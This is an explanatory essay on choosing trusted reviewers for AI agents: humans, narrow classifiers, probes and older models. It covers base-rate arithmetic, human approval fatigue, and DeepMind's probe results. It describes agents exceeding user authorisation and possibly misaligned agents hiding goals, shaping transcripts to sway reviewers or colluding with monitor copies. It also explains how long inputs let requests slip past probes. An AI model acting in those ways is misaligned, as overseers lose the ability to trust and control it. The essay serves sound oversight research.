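# Humans, narrow classifiers and older AI models as trusted reviewers of AI agents

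## What makes a reviewer a trust anchor, and which candidates are there?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop to search files, run commands, edit code and send messages. Some of these actions can do damage. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) lists user approvals, limited permissions and monitoring among the checks commonly used in practical deployments. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long relied on the simplest of these, asking the user before it ran a command or changed a file. On several subscription plans, an automated check now reviews these actions by default instead, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

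Choosing a reviewer is harder when the agent may be misaligned, meaning that it may pursue a goal nobody gave it. The main candidates are people, narrow classifiers (models trained to give one kind of label or score) and older general-purpose models that seem too weak to scheme. The reason to believe that a reviewer is not on the agent's side is different for each candidate.

An agent's assurance that an action is harmless is weak evidence, because it comes from the system whose intentions are in doubt, and a skilled deceiver would give the same assurance as an honest agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an automated reviewer that sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands, without the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

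So something else has to judge, and the operator needs a reason to trust that judge. If the reason is that a third system checked it, the operator needs a reason to trust the third system too. This continues until the operator reaches a judge that they accept for some reason other than another judge's approval.

Computer security calls that stopping point a trust anchor. For example, the Domain Name System, which turns names such as example.org into network addresses, has a security extension that lets a computer check the answers by their cryptographic signatures. A higher key authenticates each signing key, up to the key of the root zone, which has no key above it. The computer accepts the root key because somebody configured it to do so beforehand. Abley, Schlyter and colleagues (2025), in *DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone*, define a trust anchor as an entity for which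 "trust is assumed and not derived", and they place the decision to trust it outside the system that relies on it. Trust anchors can also expire. The first root key in their example file was valid from 2010 until January 2019.

For AI agents, then, a trust anchor is a component whose judgement operators trust without basing that trust on another component's judgement. They still need grounds for trusting it, and those grounds must come from somewhere other than the agent. Unlike a root key, a reviewer of agents must repeatedly decide whether commands are dangerous, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

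A trust anchor is one part of the trusted computing base (TCB), the set of all components whose failure could break the security of the whole system. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the TCB for agents includes the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the security policy and the reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action. Tools and their outputs are mostly outside it. Engineers keep the TCB small because attackers can target every part of it, and because people can inspect a small program in full. Researchers have even proved mathematically that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires.

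An AI reviewer with the power to block actions belongs inside the trusted computing base (TCB), but it is poorly suited to that role. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, includes two language-model classifiers in its TCB, one filtering what reaches the agent and one checking what it does. The design's stated priority is to rely on them less, or to prove that its deterministic layers would be a sufficient backstop. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a hardware rule against running code from a marked region of memory applies every time, while a model that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still allows 1%. An attacker can use search methods to find harmless-looking inputs that get through. They add that nobody can prove the model will always enforce the policy, and they suspect that provable defences built on such a model may be impossible.

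They are probably right about proof, but no fixed rule can determine whether "clean up old branches" was permission to delete the copies on the shared server, a case from Anthropic's incident log. A person or a model has to judge questions like that. The TCB argument still supports using few such reviewers and letting fixed rules decide whatever they can.

### Two requirements

Everyday talk of trust conflates how skilled an entity is with whose side it is on, and so do some official definitions. In one collected by NIST, the US standards institute, trust indicates an entity's ability to perform functions "correctly, fairly and impartially". Here "correctly" refers to skill, while "fairly" is closer to a matter of allegiance.

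A reviewer of a possibly misaligned agent must not work against the agent's operators and must be able to recognise harm. Here, "trusted" means only that operators assume the reviewer is not working against them. A trusted reviewer may still be no better than chance at recognising harm.

The distinction between competence and loyalty matters because operators can measure competence much more easily. They can test a clumsy reviewer on a thousand known attacks, count how many it misses, and plan around that number. A secretly hostile reviewer could catch all thousand and later let through a critical harmful action. A good test score is therefore strong evidence of competence but very weak evidence of loyalty, which needs some other support.

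### Grounds for trust

For people, that support comes from vetting and accountability. An employer checks references before granting access, and a reviewer who approves sabotage can lose the job or face prosecution. These safeguards fail often enough that security teams plan for insider threats, meaning harm from people with legitimate access. Shlegeris (2025), in *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, argues for treating AI systems as potential insider threats too. But the sanctions work on people because they have a reputation and a future to protect, and it is not obvious what a model would have to lose.

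A narrow classifier can be trusted not to side with the agent because it has no goals and does not plan or act. It takes in a command and returns a score, such as 0.93 for data theft. The score may still be wrong much of the time.

The label "classifier" does not reliably show whether this reasoning applies. Anthropic calls its reviewer a transcript classifier, but it runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model instructed to answer yes or no. The classifiers in *AgentKernel* are also language models. Restricting a model's output to one word does not remove whatever capacity for planning it has, so an absence of goals cannot be the reason to trust these systems. They are better called monitors, meaning AI models that read an agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and score or flag them.

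Operators can also trust an older model as a monitor because tests suggest that it could not carry out concealed sabotage even if it were inclined to. Redwood Research's *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* (2023) calls this the easiest way to be sure that an AI is not scheming. It also points out that the more capable a model is, the less confident anyone can be that it is harmless, so operators end up with smart models that they do not trust and weak models that they do. The paper counts people as a third resource, trusted but expensive.

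The untrusted alternative to all of these is a second copy of the agent, which is the newest model. The copy can follow work that an older model may not understand. But if the agent has hidden aims, the copy may well share them and could overlook what it ought to report. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), a survey, describes designers using such copies when a trusted monitor cannot understand the agent's reasoning. They isolate the copy and redact details of the task to keep it and the agent from colluding. Their choice is understandable, since the same survey rates review by trusted monitors as only partly effective against subtle backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses planted in code.

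### Measuring mistakes

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer flags, and the miss rate is the share that it lets through, so the two add up to one. The false alarm rate is the share of *harmless* actions that it flags. Most confusion about these rates comes from their different denominators. The base rate is the share of all reviewed actions that are harmful. It depends on the agent and its work, so a better reviewer doesn't change it.

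Many automated reviewers produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. Keeping both errors low is hard, but eliminating just one is trivial, as UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection* lecture slides hint. A system can avoid all misses by flagging everything, or all false alarms by flagging nothing.

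Anthropic's published figures for a working product show the tradeoff between false alarms and missed harmful actions. The product's reviewer has two stages. A fast check, instructed to err towards blocking, clears most actions and passes the rest to a slower stage that reasons step by step. The fast stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. With both stages running, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose to 17%.

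The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped what its user had authorised. That amounts to about nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the full system missed 5.7%. Anthropic tuned the reviewer to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, and wrote at the time that it did not see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice, so neither figure measures how often it would catch an agent that is trying to hide something.

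### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but later comparisons will use the same example. The company adds a reviewer with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate, which sounds respectable.

It catches 90 of the harmful actions and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 10,000. Of the roughly 10,090 alarms that day, 90 are real, or 0.9%. In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f*:

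share of alarms that are real = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here that is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999), or about 0.009. Harmless actions are so numerous that even the small fraction flagged by mistake far outnumbers the harmful actions caught. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

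The table applies different error rates to the invented day. The last two rows use Anthropic's measured rates only as an illustration, because Anthropic's traffic differs from the traffic in this example.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (10% missed, 1% false alarms) | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Same, but nothing missed | 100 | about 10,000 | 1.0% |
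| Same, with 0.1% false alarms | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Same, with 0.01% false alarms | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| Anthropic, fast stage only | 93 | about 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |

Cutting false alarms changes the last column a lot, but a perfect catch rate barely does. Axelsson found the same for a small computer network with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

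Overall accuracy is misleading at such base rates. The reviewer in the running example judges 99.0% of all actions correctly, but a reviewer that approved everything without looking would score higher, at 99.99%.

The share of alarms that are real matters because somebody has to go through all of them to find the harmful actions. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations and factories, and concluded that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

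All of this depends heavily on the assumed base rate. If 1 action in 100 were harmful, nearly half of the same reviewer's alarms would be real. If there were only one harmful action a day, about 1 alarm in 11,000 would be real. The example also treats every action as a separate event, whereas an act of sabotage may take several steps, and flagging any one of them might be enough to expose it.

### Before or after the action

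The consequences of an alarm depend on when the review takes place. Review before an action runs can prevent the harm, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count a prohibited action as a violation if something blocks it before execution. But the agent has to wait for the verdict, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. In the running example, the reviewer would block about 10,000 harmless actions a day. Anthropic reduces the disruption by giving the agent the reason for the refusal, and the agent usually finds another way after one retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to a human.

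Review afterwards lets the agent keep running, and the reviewer has time to see how a series of actions fits together. This suits reversible damage. For example, Anthropic lets its agent edit files inside a project without consulting the model-based reviewer, because version control allows people to review those edits later. Review afterwards works much less well for a leaked password. All 100 harmful actions in the example would already have run before the 90 alarms came in, and once data is on a stranger's server, an alarm can at best limit the damage.

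## How often do human reviewers catch a dangerous action?

A permission prompt prevents harm only if the person reading it recognises the rare request they should refuse. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of how often that happens. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even when a tester approved it, because only the displayed text had changed.

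Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. The company's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and let through only six of those that people had refused. The programmer Simon Willison notes on his blog that auto mode still let through 11% of the commands. That is 116 commands, compared with 910 for the testers. In the invented company with 100 harmful actions a day, reviewers as good as these testers would stop about 14 and let the rest run.

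People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people and do not show the same person tiring. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or how it chose when each tester would see the command. If it did not choose at random, quick and careless testers may be overrepresented among those who got past 50 prompts.

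### How far the 13.6% generalises

Sampling error is small, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 16%. A bigger concern is that Anthropic reported the study in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it was promoting one of the two reviewers it compared. The test also suits auto mode well, because it consists of clearly dangerous commands and auto mode is meant to block irreversible or destructive ones. The article gives no false alarm rate for either reviewer on this test.

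The testers' own files were also not at risk, and people in a test environment can reasonably assume that any command is safe to run. The study therefore probably understates how often developers would refuse the same command on their own production server. Higher stakes alone are unlikely to close the gap between 14% and 89%, though. The choice of obvious commands biases the result toward more refusals, since an agent with something to hide would avoid such commands.

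People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or refuse each of a simulated assistant's 18 actions over one day. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and refused only about 6% of the actions the task required.

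That test was easier because the prompts described each action in plain language, the whole study took about eleven minutes, and 39% of the prompts involved overreach. But some of the overreach was so mild that approving it was hardly a mistake. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

### What users approve in their own work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through reflexively. That may well be true, but it can't be inferred from the approval rate, because even a perfect reviewer would approve almost everything when harmful actions are rare.

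Better evidence comes from what users do to avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language such as Python, which in effect allows any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% reported that they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was similar for people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) and for the rest (67%), and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

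Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without looking closely, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more incidents and click through more prompts.

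Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that people pay attention when they have an opinion about what they are reviewing. The figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions, since a user may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, rated 7 out of 10 for severity. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode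 sessions.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and they are hard to compare because the article does not give the flagging rate for either mode. Suppose the pipeline flagged 1% of all manual sessions and 3% of all auto mode sessions, and missed no serious harm. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so manual approval would have been slightly safer.

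Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. Someone working on a live customer database has a good reason to keep the prompts on, and mistakes there are more likely to be severe. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If users follow that advice, the riskiest work ends up in the manual group, and the 6.3% may partly reflect the riskier work rather than the reviewing.

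The two groups may also differ in skill. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often and interrupted the agent more often. The 1,053-tester study avoids this problem because people and the automated check judged the same commands.

### Why attention fails

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" to describe how people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Laboratory experiments suggest that the rarity of harmful actions, and not only the tiredness the name implies, is a major reason reviewers miss them.

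People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among other objects on a cluttered screen, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that when targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects about as well, but needed more evidence before reporting one. This is similar to an operator raising the score at which an automated reviewer flags an action.

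Harmful actions may be far rarer than one in a hundred, so the effect on people who approve an agent's actions could be even larger. However, the effect was measured with pictures of tools and may not apply to shell commands, and one result from Yan does not fit it. In another version of that experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions and left participants with ten to judge, seven of which were overreach. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the people who judged all 18 actions.

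Attention also declines the longer someone keeps watch, even if the targets are no rarer. Norman Mackworth studied this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), after wartime radar operators had missed signals on long watches. His participants spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank clock face and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. The drop among Anthropic's testers looks similar, although, unlike Mackworth's participants, they were also doing a coding task.

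Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with a set of gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that announced important events and was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded to 59% of these events, while students without it responded to 97% of them. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

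An agent's proposed command is a recommendation too, and it usually comes from a system that has been right many times before. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who hand their work to agents also gradually lose the skill to judge it. It is a position paper and reports no new experiment.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers become less strict with AI agents over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people on the code-hosting site GitHub who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers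 had not become more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

Even an attentive reviewer can lack the information needed to catch a dangerous action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt showed a command without its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script. However carefully reviewers read the prompt, they would have to open the script to know what it does.

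### Confident reviewers who miss the fault

People who do check can still miss the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants were warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39%. A third of the tasks contained such a defect, so rarity cannot explain most of the misses.

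Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each task, but the ratings barely indicated whether they had fixed the defect. They gave a 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 rated defects that they failed to fix. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for defects that they fixed and 4.12 for defects that they did not. The success rate varied much more, from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

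Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether participants dealt with the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, so the comparison does not show that slower reviewers find more. Advanced programmers also succeeded more often than beginners (57% versus 17%).

Most of the misses came from people who had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but they often tested the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code calculated a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise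 what it meant.

People seemed to pay closer attention after an obvious failure, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is weak at best. The tasks were also short and artificial. One participant reported putting in less effort because the stakes felt low, and Anthropic's testers may have felt the same.

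Clearer displays do not necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies with twelve people each and a new way to show what an agent had done. The new display helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

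| Experiment | Reviewers | What they had to catch | How common it was | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A clearly dangerous command | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people from outside software | Actions beyond the task, in plain language | 7 of 18 prompts | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with basic Python or better | A silent defect in code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% (found and fixed) |

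These experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ. Still, human reviewers' catch rate clearly varies, and it was lowest in the setting most like everyday approval of a coding agent's commands.

### The case for people

Most of this evidence is about people answering prompts or checking code in a hurry. But one advantage human reviewers have over a model is that they know what the work is for. A user who asks an agent to clean up old branches knows whether a colleague still needs one of them, while a model reading the transcript has to guess.

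The user can also change what the agent is allowed to do. If someone understands that the assistant wants to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and says yes, they have authorised the purchase, even though Yan counted it as overreach. Some apparent misses by human reviewers are therefore changes of mind. However, approving a command without understanding it is a mistake, and a log of approvals does not show which of the two happened.

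People can also investigate outside the transcript by phoning the colleague, logging in to the server or checking that the backup exists. This is particularly useful against a misaligned agent, because the agent writes much of the transcript and could shape it to persuade the reviewer, but it has no influence over what the colleague says. Operators could give an automated reviewer tools for some of these checks, though it would then be an agent itself.

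Finally, people have the authority to revoke the agent's credentials, halt a project or call the police, and they can be held responsible for the decision. But holding them responsible is only useful if they had a real chance to judge the action. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four conditions for effective oversight: knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing what it does, controlling it, and intervening in time. A yes-or-no prompt in the middle of other work gives users some control but very little of the knowledge they need, so a developer who clicks "approve" on an opaque script takes the blame for a decision they could not really make.

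### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and intervene or override them. The article sets no minimum catch rate. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

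"High-risk" refers to particular uses, such as screening job applicants, and to AI in certain regulated products. A coding agent does not fall under the rule just because it can delete files.

The duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

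### Decisions that suit people

People are best suited to making a few consequential decisions, with enough time and information to investigate each one. Developers seem to want roughly this, since 65% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms have independently adopted pauses before consequential actions. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can hand control back to a person, who can then approve the action, reject it or change its details.

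Pausing to check an agent's work at well-chosen moments doesn't have to slow people down. In an experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming the work at intermediate points took 13.54% less time than confirming it only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. These results don't measure how well people catch hostile actions. Chen (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, concludes that more human involvement is not enough by itself, and that oversight depends on bringing the decisive moments to people's attention in time to act.

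The agent should not choose when to ask for human review, since an agent with something to hide would not ask. Fixed rules can require review in the clearest cases, such as deleting production data or granting administrator rights. People can help write these rules before the agent starts, when no action is waiting for their answer.

But people may not use the opportunity well. Some of Yan's participants set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to decide each of those cases when prompted. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

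Users reject plans often enough to suggest that plans are also a reasonable thing to show people. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a plan cannot catch a mistake in the details. For example, a user could approve the sensible plan "Back up the database, then update it" and a later command could still name the wrong server, so something else has to check the commands.

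A refusal also works better when it covers the goal as well as the command. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the person could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. An instruction such as "Don't delete anything on the shared server" would have been easier to enforce than a series of refusals.

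Where people have to watch for rare events, operators can plant examples. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a good threshold for reporting a target through later stretches in which targets were rare. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different work or more training. They also recommend against using a reviewer who benefits from a quick approval, which rules out the developer waiting for the agent to finish. Planted errors would also let each company measure how often its own reviewers catch errors in its own work, instead of relying on the 13.6% from someone else's test environment.

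## What can a narrow classifier detect, and where does it fail?

Approval fatigue does not affect a narrow classifier. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it gives the same command the same score no matter how many it has already processed. Some narrow classifiers also cost so little that an operator can run them on everything. A narrow classifier's mistakes come mainly from its training examples and from the ways real traffic differs from them.

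### Three things called classifiers

A probe is a small classifier that reads a larger model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. A trained text classifier is a separate model that reads the text itself. People also use "classifier" for a general-purpose model that is given a text and one fixed yes-or-no question, like the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode.

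McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes, text classifiers and prompted models for the same task in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta. To make text classifiers, they replaced the layer that predicts the next word in smaller language models with one that outputs a score, then retrained each model on labelled examples. They also prompted unmodified models. These often refused to answer questions about sensitive texts, so the researchers wrote two possible answers and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them.

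Probes and trained text classifiers are narrow because they can only produce a score. A general model asked a fixed question has a narrow job but keeps its other abilities, so it is a monitor rather than a narrow classifier.

A language model retrained to output a score is less clearly a narrow classifier than a linear probe, which consists of one weight for each number in an activation, plus a constant. The retrained model can no longer write sentences, but it keeps most of the network that used to write them, and it is hard to say what that network computes to produce the score.

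### How a linear probe works

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in layers. Each layer represents every token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The probe takes these vectors from one layer, often near the middle of the model. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80.

The probe multiplies each token's vector by a vector of learned weights, which gives one score per token. It then averages the token scores, adds a constant and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

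score = σ( (1/*n*) Σ **w** · **x**ⱼ + *b* ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *n* is the number of tokens, **x**ⱼ is the activation vector of token *j*, **w** is the weight vector and *b* is the constant. The probe flags the text if the score is above a threshold.

Suppose that each vector had only two numbers, and that training had produced the weights (2, −1) and the constant −1. For the text "copy the passwords", the calculation might look like this:

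| Token | Activation | Multiplied by the weights | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy | (1, 2) | 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 | 0 |
| the | (0, 1) | 2 × 0 − 1 × 1 | −1 |
| passwords | (4, 1) | 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 | 7 |

The average is 2, and adding the constant gives 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, a probe with a threshold of 0.5 flags the text.

On a graph of the two numbers, this probe's boundary is the straight line 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ = 1, and the probe flags every text whose average activation falls on one side of it. With thousands of numbers, the line becomes a flat surface. The probe can detect only what the model already represents in a way that a flat surface can separate.

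Training adjusts the weights and the constant to minimise the average loss over texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The loss on a text is −ln(score) if the label is "harmful" and −ln(1 − score) if it is "harmless". A score of 0.73 therefore gives a loss of 0.31 on a text labelled harmful and 1.31 on one labelled harmless.

A classifier can reduce its training loss by using any difference between the two sets of texts, even one unrelated to harm. McKenzie and colleagues ran into this problem because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, overused particular words in the examples it wrote. They had to filter out examples whose label was obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

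### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to recognise users asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and tested them on this task, which is close to real use. This is hard because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, someone who asks how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 is probably studying security.

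The researchers trained their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on other kinds of text. This measured the effect of distribution shift, a systematic difference between a classifier's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. Changing the design helped much more than choosing among starting points.

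The table gives some of the results. The attention probe learns which tokens should count most in its average. The windowed version, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments, computes such an average for every run of ten tokens and outputs the highest.

| Classifier | False alarms, short coding requests | False alarms, long coding requests | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
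|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Windowed attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The windowed probe and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of short attacks. Kramár and colleagues also combine all the error rates into one weighted figure, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe scores 2.64% and Flash 2.04%, where lower is better. One passage in the paper ranks a variant of the probe ahead of every language model, but the results table gives that variant 2.50%, slightly behind Flash. The uncertainty is wide enough that it is fair to call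 the probes and Flash comparable.

The probe achieves this with less than one ten-thousandth of the compute. Gemini already computes its activations to answer the user, so the probe adds only its own small calculation. Google has since put misuse probes into user-facing Gemini products.

Some of the comparisons use few examples. The windowed probe flagged 11.5% of harmless conversations about security, while Flash flagged 19.7%. Every percentage on this test is a multiple of 1/61, so the test probably had 61 conversations, of which the probe flagged seven and Flash flagged twelve.

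### Why long inputs are difficult

The linear probe that took a plain average missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. Each long attack was a harmful request placed before, after or between large collections of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts were made in a similar way and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Averaging explains much of the failure. Suppose someone adds 97 tokens that each score 0 to "copy the passwords". The total is still 6, but the average falls from 2 to 0.06. Adding the constant gives −0.94, which corresponds to a score of about 0.28. The probe in the example no longer flags the text, although it still contains the request for passwords.

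A probe could output its highest token score instead. The word "passwords" would then score 7 however much text surrounds it. But the longer a harmless text is, the more likely it is that some token will score high by accident. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a text of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a text of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, but false alarms were still common in one of the designs that took the highest score. It caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

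The moving-average probe has a milder version of this problem. It gives most weight to the latest few tokens and reports the highest value reached. It missed only 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of the harmless security conversations.

The windowed probe is a compromise between averaging token scores and taking their maximum, and it worked well on long inputs even though it wasn't trained on any. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs also worked, cutting the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it increased the cost of training 22-fold. An automated search through about 2,500 designs found probes that also relied on high-scoring tokens and did about as well as the windowed probe.

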